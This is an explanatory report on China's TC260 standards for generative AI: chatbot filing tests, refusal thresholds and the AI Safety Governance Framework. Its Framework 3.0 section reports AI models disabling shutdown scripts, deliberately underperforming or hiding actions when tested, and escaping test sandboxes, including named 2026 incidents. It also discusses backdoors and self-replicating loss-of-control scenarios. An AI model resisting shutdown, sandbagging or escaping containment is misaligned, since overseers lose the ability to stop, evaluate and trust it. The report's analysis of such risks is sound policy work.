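# TC260 and China's voluntary technical standards for generative AI

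## What is TC260, and how can a voluntary standard bind an AI company?

TC260, formally National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes China's national cybersecurity standards. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the government body that issues the country's national standards. Since 2023 the committee has also drafted technical texts for generative AI, meaning services that produce text, images, audio or video. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, and include a safety assessment. The tests in that assessment come from TC260. They are formally voluntary, but companies have good reasons to run them, mainly that the CAC reads the results.

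### Who writes the standards

Older literature calls the committee the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. TC260 still used that name in October 2023, on the cover of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and had taken the present one by the time it released the final text four months later. That final text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), has the number TC260-003. ("Safety" here translates *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, so some English versions of the title have "security" instead.)

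TC260 had published over 400 national standards by April 2026 and had more than 80 others in development, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization.

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, but its chairman comes from the regulator, the CAC. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the committee's meeting in Zhuhai on 31 March 2026 lists Wang Jingtao as both deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules* (Sacks, Shi and Triolo, 2018) had already described TC260 as sitting under the CAC, even though the committee is much older, and as drawing legitimacy from the CAC's job of coordinating other ministries. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute, serves as TC260's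 secretariat and is listed first among the organisations that drafted TC260-003.

That list has 35 names. Some are state bodies, such as the national computer emergency response centre and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang and several other universities took part, as did the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The rest are mostly companies, and many of them build the models that the document covers: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime, iFlytek, Baichuan and Zhipu AI. These companies therefore helped write the requirements that their own models are assessed against, alongside people from institutes close to the regulator. DeepSeek and 01.AI joined the drafters for the successor, the recommended national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

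Foreign firms had a weaker position. No European company was among the principal drafters of TC260-003, according to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*. Before the release, TC260 held several closed-door briefings where domestic and foreign companies could question the drafters. It took no formal comments at the briefings and asked companies to email their feedback. A few foreign firms objected to parts of the draft. Foreign firms have since gained some access. In spring 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI security, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory. Its 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC.

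### Mandatory, recommended and lower

TC260 produces texts of several ranks, and only the top one binds companies by law.

| Type of text | Issuer | Formal force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB (national standard) | Standardization Administration | Mandatory | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025 |
| GB/T (national standard) | Standardization Administration | Recommended | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services |
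| Technical document | TC260, in its own name | None of its own | TC260-003 |
| Practice guide | TC260 | None of its own | Guide to emergency response for generative AI services |

Article 2 of the Standardization Law, in the revision that took effect on 1 January 2018, distinguishes the first two rows. Companies must follow mandatory standards, but the law only encourages them to follow recommended ones, as IAPP's *Old rules, new specification for data protection in mainland China* explains. Technical documents rank below both. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls them interim "quasi-standards" in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). TC260 uses them to prepare a national standard or to fill in while none exists.

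TC260 issued TC260-003 as a technical document because companies needed to know quickly how to comply with a new regulation, according to SESEC. Technical documents are faster to issue because, unlike national standards, they do not require an open call for organisations to help draft them. On the day it released TC260-003, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national version. The Standardization Administration issued that version, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. For the twenty months between the release of TC260-003 and that date, the most detailed Chinese text on how to test a chatbot did not have the rank of a recommended standard.

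Practice guides can follow the same path. LexisNexis describes one that sorts security incidents in generative AI services into classes and grades and sets out how to respond to each. Another, outside AI, is meant to be the testing basis for a security label that the CAC plans for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras. TC260's secretariat released a draft of that guide in March 2026, and within weeks the committee was discussing a proposal to turn it into a national standard.

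The CAC can also ask for a binding standard. WG9 is preparing two mandatory AI standards. One covers services that imitate a human companion, and the group's leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027. The CAC proposed the other, on AI agents, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. SESEC reports that the agent standard met objections because it would be mandatory: the definition of an agent remains unclear, the technology is immature, and some participants fear that binding rules this early would hold back innovation. A recommended standard avoids much of that argument because nobody has to agree in advance that every line should have the force of law.

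### From the regulation to the test report

The binding part of the system is a regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other departments issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or in-house business tools.

Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to undergo a security assessment in accordance with "relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under an earlier regulation on recommendation systems. The Library of Congress (2023) noted that the April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of anyone offering generative AI to the public. The final version narrowed this to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, a category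 that easily includes a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss the news with millions of users.

Article 17 specifies neither the number of test questions nor an acceptable rate of bad answers, so a company reading it alone would not know what to put in its report. Geopolitechs describes the whole regulation as broad and the industry as needing operational detail. Work on that detail began in June 2023, a month before the regulation appeared.

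Chapter 4 of TC260-003 presents the document as support for the Interim Measures and directs providers who are filing to assess themselves by the methods in chapter 9 and submit the report. Chapter 9 sets numerical thresholds. For example, at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed safety risks. The provider may do the testing itself or hire an outside agency, but either way the report must give a separate result for each provision, with supporting material. If the company did the work in-house, at least three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of legal matters.

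The company submits the finished package to the local cyberspace office, and the filing is complete once the national CAC has accepted it. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed just has to register with the local office.

The official who reads the report can use the same document. TC260-003 states in its scope that the "main oversight department" may use it as a reference for judging how safe a service is, and this gives the document most of its force. A company could in principle design its own safety tests, but the department would judge them against TC260's standard, and the department's deputy director chairs TC260.

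The instruction to follow TC260's requirements in the assessment is in chapter 4 of TC260-003, which has no binding force of its own. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers only in general terms to state provisions. SESEC writes that providers must follow TC260's requirements "according to the Interim Measures", but the Measures cannot have named TC260-003, which appeared seven months later.

The successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps this arrangement. The introduction to the full text, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), repeats Article 17's language on public opinion and social mobilisation, and lists support for "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation" as a purpose of the standard. It also adds third-party evaluation bodies to those who may use the standard as a reference.

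### An earlier case: the Personal Information Security Specification

China had earlier taken a similar approach to privacy. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law required companies to obtain consent before collecting personal data but gave little further detail. TC260 supplied more detail in a recommended standard, GB/T 35273-2017, usually called the Personal Information Security Specification. The Standardization Administration released it on 2 January 2018, effective 1 May.

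The CAC held a company to the voluntary standard four days after its publication and almost four months before it took effect in May. At the end of 2017, the payment app Alipay had offered users a summary of their year's spending and, by default, enrolled those who opened it in Sesame Credit, a credit-scoring scheme that could then collect and share their data. On the first Saturday of January, the CAC summoned representatives of Ant Financial, Alipay's parent company, and told them that they had failed to meet the country's personal information security standards, the South China Morning Post reported. Privacy International's *Chinese regulator rebukes Ant Financial for automatic credit scoring enrollment* reports that the regulator named two breaches, one of the new national standard and one of a data-protection pledge that Ant had signed in 2017.

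The legal newsletter site JD Supra cites the episode as an example of authorities using the Specification as a basis for administrative decisions, but Caixin Global's *Ant Financial to Review Privacy Policy After Receiving Slap on Wrist* (2018) mentions only the broken pledge. Ant apologised, promised to review all its business lines and set up a department for personal information protection. A law professor told Caixin that the prompt apology had spared the company administrative penalties. The case is an example of a regulator measuring a company against a recommended standard and getting it to change its behaviour, but not of a fine for breaking such a standard.

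Inside Privacy's *China Issues New Personal Information Protection Standard*, written by lawyers at the firm Covington, called the Specification nominally voluntary but said it set out the practices regulators would expect when they audited companies. Samm Sacks, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in *New China Data Privacy Standard Looks More Far-Reaching than GDPR* that Chinese standards in general are better understood as a kind of regulation than as the voluntary technical frameworks Western readers associate with the word "standard". They are not legally binding, but officials consult them in reviews and approvals, which gives companies a strong incentive to comply.

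Her article drew a reply from Hong Yanqing, the Specification's lead drafter, who is also listed as a drafter of TC260-003. Sacks reported the exchange in CSIS's *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*. Hong said the Specification offers a guideline for complying with the law and may not be the only way to do so. Sacks also reported a consensus among legal experts that Chinese and foreign companies would need to comply with the Specification, because nothing else spelled out in concrete terms what the government wanted.

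The exchange also showed that following such a standard may give a company no firm protection, even though falling short of it could get the company into trouble. The Cybersecurity Law made consent the only ground for collecting personal data. Hong and his colleagues thought this too rigid and wrote exemptions into the Specification, for example for data a company needs to perform a contract. He compared the drafting to "dancing with shackles". But a recommended standard cannot override a law, and Sacks warned that a company relying on the exemptions had no assurance that enforcement officials would honour them.

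Over the next three years, the specification came to play the role Sacks had expected. Sacks and colleagues observed in December 2018 that authorities had already used it as a reference in enforcement, and that the Ministry of Public Security, a rival of the CAC in this field, had cited it as "indispensable" in its own draft guidelines. DigiChina's *China's Personal Information Security Specification* (2019), a translation from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, introduced it as the "effective centerpiece" of the emerging data regime. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, called it technically nonbinding but also the primary regulatory reference in China. China's parliament later passed a full privacy law, but the practice of pairing a law with a recommended standard continued. When a new standard on sensitive personal information came out in 2025, Morgan Lewis' *China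 Issues New National Standard on Security Requirements for Sensitive Personal Information* (2025) advised clients that it was nonmandatory but that regulators might rely on it during inspections.

TC260's position is stronger for generative AI than it was for privacy because companies go to the regulator before they launch a chatbot. Regulators applied the privacy Specification to products already on the market, so they had to notice a problem and then act. An official who finds a chatbot's safety report inadequate can leave the filing incomplete, without having to bring a case or justify a penalty.

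### Does a company have to comply?

An AI company does have to file. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of October, and that 955 apps had registered because they call a filed model. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations dated from September and October. At the end of June there had been 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so registrations grew by 60% in four months. Foreign companies go through the procedure too. Apple completed a filing in November to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

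After launch, every app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Regulators, competitors and app stores can therefore easily spot an unfiled service. A provider that breaks the Interim Measures faces the penalties in Article 21, which range from a warning to an order suspending the service.

None of this proves that a company must follow TC260's text in particular. The CAC's notice gives the Interim Measures as the basis for filing and names no standard. It also lists only successful filings. Without a count of the filings officials turned back, or their reasons, an outsider cannot tell how often a poor score under chapter 9 has kept a product off the market, or whether officials approve reports that miss a threshold.

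There is a respectable legal case that the standard binds nobody. On this view, the obligation to assess and file comes entirely from the regulation, and TC260's text is one accepted way of meeting it. The Standardization Law supports this reading, as does Geopolitechs, which describes the national standard as advisory and says companies can choose whether to comply. Hong said much the same of his Specification. TC260-003 also lets a provider use other measures if it explains them and proves that they achieve the same level of safety.

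This seems right as a description of the law, but it is less useful as advice to a company because the burden falls unevenly. A provider that follows TC260's methods has to show that it followed them, while one that uses other methods has to show that they are as good. The official who judges this has no published obligation to agree, and competitors that followed the standard are already on the market. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, expresses the usual industry view that complying with a recommended standard becomes "a de facto obligation" once regulators refer to it in enforcement.

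However, the pressure to comply is probably stronger for some provisions than for others. In a note to their 2026 translation of the Standardization Administration's text, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025 are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they replace their models. Some provisions are easy for an official to check. For example, anyone with access to a model can test a reported refusal rate of 97% by asking it a few hundred questions. It is harder to check whether the company obtained separate consent from every person whose sensitive data is in its training set, because the official has to rely largely on the company's own records.

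## What must a provider do under TC260-003 and its successor?

A provider must keep certain risks out of its training data and its model's answers, and show by sampling that it has mostly succeeded. An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 such risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
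| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, misuse of personal information |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medicine or counselling |

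Regulators in any country would recognize much of this list. The political items are more specific to China and are also vague. A truthful answer about a famine or a protest, for example, could harm the image of the state. The political items also get the most attention in testing. A provider's list of banned keywords should have at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it needs none for the other three groups.

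### From training data to a running service

Before collecting training data, a provider must sample each prospective source. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (which in practice means any of the first 29 risks), the provider may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check on the data it collects, then filter all of it before training, even data from sources that passed.

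A provider must have a licence for open-source datasets, a contract for purchased ones, and collection records for anything it scraped from the web. It may not scrape sites that have opted out, or train on information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules. If it uses foreign data, it must combine this "reasonably" with domestic data, but TC260 gives no ratio. It needs people's consent to use their personal information, and separate consent if that information is sensitive.

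The provider must also train and test the people who label training examples, and nobody may review their own labels. At least one reviewer must approve every label used to train the model on safety.

A company that builds on another firm's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, must choose one that has completed filing. During training, the provider must treat safety as one of the main measures of a good answer. Once the service is running, the provider must check what users type in every conversation and steer the model towards "positive" content.

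A provider must let users stop it from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu. It must also take measures such as suspending the service for anyone who enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article that describes this as a requirement for Chinese operators. The provider also needs staff to monitor the service, a way to handle complaints, and a new safety assessment after every important model update. It must assess whether its supply of chips and software is secure and likely to continue.

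### A worked example

A company that wants to file a new chatbot first prepares a library of 10,000 keywords and a bank of 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of 500 that it should answer.

The company first checks its training data. Staff read 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must contain none of the risks. Software then screens at least 10% of the whole dataset, using keywords and classification models (programs that sort content into categories), and at least 98% of the screened items must pass.

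The company next tests the model's answers by asking it 1,000 questions from the main bank. At least 900 answers must be clean. The company does this three times, checking the answers once with human reviewers, once with keywords and once with a classification model. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, so filtering out bad answers before they reach the user should not improve the score.

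The company then tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse at most 15 of 300 that it should answer.

Without that last limit, the easiest way to pass would be a chatbot that refused everything. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so such a chatbot would score 100% for clean answers and 100% on the questions it should refuse. The bank of questions it should answer prevents this. Its 13 topics include the subjects a nervous developer would most want to avoid, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If the questions were spread evenly, a sample of 300 would contain about 23 on each topic, so a chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese history at all would fail. However, the test only measures whether the model answers, so reciting the official account of an event counts as an answer.

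Each test uses a sample, so a model near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance. If 90% of a model's answers are clean, the number of clean answers in a sample of 1,000 varies around 900 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. Such a model passes a single test slightly more than half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 91.5%. (This assumes a question bank much larger than the sample. With only 2,000 questions in the bank, about 91% is enough.) If the three test methods judge alike and each use a separate sample, the 90% model passes all three about one time in seven. However, TC260-003 does not limit how often a provider may draw a new sample and try again.

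### How much room does a provider have?

TC260-003 distinguishes between what a provider "shall" do and what it "should" do, and results on the "should" items do not affect the overall conclusion of the assessment. These items include some of the standard's best-known numbers, such as the 10,000 keywords and the 2,000 test questions. A much smaller question bank would still be a problem, because the provider has to draw 1,000 questions from it.

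As an alternative to equivalent measures, a provider that has tried and failed to meet a "shall" requirement can describe what it did and how it plans to comply later. The report's conclusion is then that the requirements are "partially met". TC260-003 does not specify how officials should handle such a report.

The provider's greatest freedom is probably that it writes its own test questions. TC260 sets a minimum number for each topic but doesn't supply the questions, so two companies can pass the same test with question banks of very different difficulty. The provider also chooses the mix of topics above those minimums. For example, a company could include only the minimum 20 questions on China's political system in its 500-question bank of things the model should answer. A sample of 300 would then contain about 12 of them, and the model could refuse all 12 and stay under the limit of 15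 refusals.

Officials may require more than the standard does. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Both figures are at least ten times the minimum in TC260-003. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but if its report is right, companies that met only the published minimums would have fallen well short.

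### What changed in the national standard

GB/T 45654-2025 keeps the 31 risks and nearly all the pass marks. The main difference is that some are now in the body of the standard, which contains its requirements, and others are in appendices labelled "for reference".

| Provision | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit on bad content in a data source | Requirement | Requirement |
| 90% clean answers | Requirement, with three tests | Requirement in the body; the appendix describes a manual and a technical test |
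| List of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Reference appendix |
| 96% and 98% clean training data | Requirement | Reference appendix |
| Sizes of keyword library and question banks | Partly "should" items | Reference appendix |
| Refusal rates of 95% and 5% | Requirement | Reference appendix |
| Suspending users | After three entries in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces its own limits |
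| Foundation model from another firm | Must have completed filing | No provision |
| Security of chip supply | Provider must assess it | No provision |
| Deception, self-replication, biological and chemical weapons | General duty of caution | No provision |
| Equivalent measures and three signatures on the report | Included | No provision |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No provision | Regular inspection |
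| Models that run on the user's device | No provision | Rules on activation, logs and updates |

("Requirement" and "binding" describe a provision's place inside the document, not its legal force.)

The body of the new standard still requires a provider to refuse extreme questions and answer all others, but it no longer states how often the model must succeed. Under a strict reading, a company could miss the 95% refusal rate and still conform. The change probably matters less in practice, because an assessor has little to work from besides Appendix B. This appendix takes up more than half of the standard in English translation and describes, for each provision, which records to open, what to test and when to mark the result as non-compliant. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the new rules, presents a 2,000-question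 exam and a refusal rate of at least 95% as requirements, though both numbers come from the reference appendix.

Appendix B is tougher than the older text in one respect, because question banks must now cover every language and medium (such as images or audio) that the service supports. The appendix marks a few items as optional, such as telling the public which foundation model the provider uses.

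The deletions happened in two stages. TC260's May 2024 draft omitted the rule on filed foundation models and the passage on deception and weapons but kept the chip check. It gave the 90% rate only in its reference appendix. For the final version, the drafters removed the chip check and moved the 90% rate into the body.

Dropping the rule on filed models will probably change little, because an app can use the simpler registration procedure only if the model it calls has already completed filing. The passage on deception, self-replication and weapons was only an instruction to pay attention to these risks, with no test or threshold. TC260 has since addressed them in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

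The successor adds more concrete rules on backdoors and on-device models. Providers must now regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain input appears, and deal with any they find. The older text was written for models that run on the provider's own servers, but a model on a phone can work offline, where the provider cannot monitor what users type. TC260 therefore requires a safety module on the device that checks the model's output against a keyword library, keeps logs and updates itself when the device reconnects.

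Two companion standards give more detail on training. GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* dates its entry into force to 1 November 2025, the same day as the main standard. GB/T 45674 covers data labelling, including the security of labelling platforms and staff management. CSET (2025), the Georgetown centre that translated the main texts, said in a December 2025 overview that it had still not found a public copy of the final version of either companion, although both dated from April. It saw this as a step backwards in transparency, and also raised the doubt about compliance that its staff repeated in their 2026 translation.

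### How do the models behave?

Several groups of outside researchers have tested Chinese models. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, came close to repeating the official test. They wrote 3,100 questions based on the 31 risks in TC260-003 and put them to seven Chinese models. They used two other language models to judge the answers and had people check a sample. They left out the two risks for sensitive services, which require expert knowledge to judge.

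The standard allows up to 10% of answers to be unsafe. In Chinese, the average rates of unsafe answers across the four remaining groups of risks were about 4% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Tencent's Hunyuan, 6% for Moonshot and 9% for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models exceeded the limit: Doubao at 19%, DeepSeek-R1 at 22% and QwQ-32B at 27%. In English, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to more than half of the questions in every group. That would matter more under the new standard, which includes tests in every supported language.

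These results do not prove that the three models would have failed their filings, because the companies would have used different questions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an unsafe rate of 4.5% on core socialist values and 14.1% on discrimination. In a 2,000-question bank, the minimums for each risk account for only 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. If those were all about socialist values, V3's expected unsafe rate would be about 7%, and it would pass comfortably. If they were all about discrimination, the rate would be over 11%, and V3 would probably fail.

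The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Telecomlive, reports that a cottage industry of agencies coaches chatbots for the government's test. This is another reason for caution, because a model coached on likely questions may do worse on new ones.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, on matters such as censored protests and jailed dissidents. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. This is roughly the pattern that the two refusal tests reward, but Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot show that regulation caused it. They also found false answers, which a refusal test would still count as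 answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Some models refuse more than TC260's text requires. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Moonshot's Kimi helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one. The four models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government. A lawful petition is hardly an "obviously extreme" question, so under both TC260 texts the model should help. But the bank of questions that a model should answer has no category for such requests,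 so refusing them does not lower a provider's test result. American models also refused more often when the setting was China (23% versus 0%), so Chinese regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad shrank by 42 percentage points, partly because the models sidestepped 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they pointed the user to official channels. Neither TC260 text defines a refusal, so a provider has some choice about how to count evasive replies. Models can also replace an answer with the official position. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Kimi did this in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, even when the question was about another country.

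## What does the AI Safety Governance Framework add?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers risks that the chatbot tests leave out, such as models that resist shutdown or could help someone build a weapon. It pairs each broad kind of risk with technical remedies and management measures, and gives advice to developers, companies that deploy models, and users. It has no pass marks, and companies do not have to report whether they follow it before they launch a product.

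TC260 has released a new version of the Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. The CAC's announcement of the second version, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document of TC260. TC260-003 has the same formal rank, but companies run its tests because of the filing procedure, which does not cover the Framework.

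### How the Framework treats one risk

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer direct or stop. Version 2.0 of the framework, from 2025, illustrates how TC260 handles such a risk.

The framework describes a risk that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

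As a countermeasure, the framework recommends "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, as quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when something goes wrong, while one-click control lets a person do it. An appendix adds the general principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

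The framework then gives guidelines for each stage of a system's life: research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures. One measure for developers is a version rollback mechanism, which lets them return to an earlier version of a model if a new one has problems.

A developer who followed all of this would have a stop button, a backup and a person in charge. However, TC260 does not specify how quickly the button must work or set a test to show that it does. The remedies also fit the risk poorly, because a stop button and a rollback work only on machines the developer still controls, while the scenario involves an AI that has copied itself and found resources elsewhere.

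Other entries vary in how practical they are. For weapons, version 2.0 has a fairly concrete instruction to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. For open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, it recommends only a stronger assessment of how a model's flaws spread to those built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this recommendation unsatisfying.

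### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, under the guidance of the CAC and with input from companies and researchers. The introduction to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals the Chinese government made the year before. Version 1.0 already covered loss of control, and TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, replicates, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most capable models. Geopolitechs compared version 1.0 to a declaration and the next version to an instruction manual.

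Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, again under the CAC's guidance, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Chinese developers had by then released many open-source models, and Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. One risk is that criminals could more easily train their own "malicious models". TC260 also wrote at more length than before about terrorists obtaining knowledge of weapons, falling demand for labour, and people losing the ability to study and create without AI.

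Hong Yanqing, the lead drafter of the privacy Specification, wrote an explainer of version 2.0. He considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes, because it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

Version 2.0 also introduced risk grading, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A model that recommends films to a few thousand people would presumably get a lower grade than the same model running part of a power grid. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and grading gives companies and ministries a basis for deciding which to deal with first. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. Sheehan and Singer thought it still rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

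Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 organised the drafting, again under the CAC's guidance. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the participants.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with five principles:

- Tolerate innovation, but act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival.
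- Grade risks and match the measures to the grade.
- Combine technical and management measures, with separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users.
- Cooperate internationally, including through the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- Make applications trustworthy and prevent loss of control.

The passage that introduces them gives the development of AI as the first priority.

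The risks fall into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and TC260 lists 17 of them under models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. They include invented answers, poisoned training data and the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software. (TC260 had dropped a check on chip supply from its final chatbot standard.) Application risks come from how people use AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

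Much of the new material on application risks concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misinterpret what the user wants, call a tool that someone has tampered with, or rely on false information planted in its memory. The framework also covers robots and other AI with a physical body, and cyberattacks that agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that the new emphasis is there because what agents do in virtual space now has tangible effects in the real world (interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

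Version 3.0 also treats loss of control as partly a present problem, whereas earlier versions treated it as a future scenario. TC260 still lists it among the derivative risks, but now also lists unexpected autonomous behaviour as an inherent risk of models and describes reported cases. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

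TC260 does not name the models, but The Straits Times reports two such incidents from 2026. In July, escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face later analysed. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox.

TC260 adds in the preface a warning about self-improving AI. It sees signs that models already improve themselves in a way that speeds up their own development, and says the pace and direction of the technology could go beyond what people can foresee and control. It recommends attention and vigilance.

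Version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision, with some allowance for mistakes. (These are different from a testing sandbox, the isolated computer environment that Kimi K3 got around.) Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the Framework's approach to testing in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. This resembles the filing procedure for chatbots, but without agreed pass marks, regulators making spot checks have much less to compare the results with.

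Version 3.0 ends with three appendices. One gives the principles for grading risks, and another covers trustworthy AI, as the 2025 appendix did. The third, a risk management framework for agents, takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text.

### Is it a roadmap for firmer rules?

Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 of the Framework is an "actionable roadmap" of the standards and other regulatory tools for Chinese officials to prepare. If they are right, companies can use it to anticipate what TC260 will later ask of them. So far the Framework has been a fairly good guide to the subjects of later standards, but a poor guide to when TC260 will set measurable limits, especially on frontier risks.

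Several texts on the same subjects have appeared since version 1.0, but their connection with the Framework varies.

| Text | Date | Connection with the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI Safety Standards System 1.0 | January 2025 | Maps the standards needed to implement version 1.0 |
| GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content | In force September 2025 | Part of that plan, but the Interim Measures already required some labels |
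| Emergency response guide | 22 September 2025 | Appeared a week after version 2.0 |
| Call for drafters of a risk-grading standard | 25 September 2025 | Takes up the grading scheme introduced in version 2.0 |
| CAC's joint guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Similar wording on human decisions |
| Mandatory standard on agents | In drafting, spring 2026 | Under way before version 3.0 |
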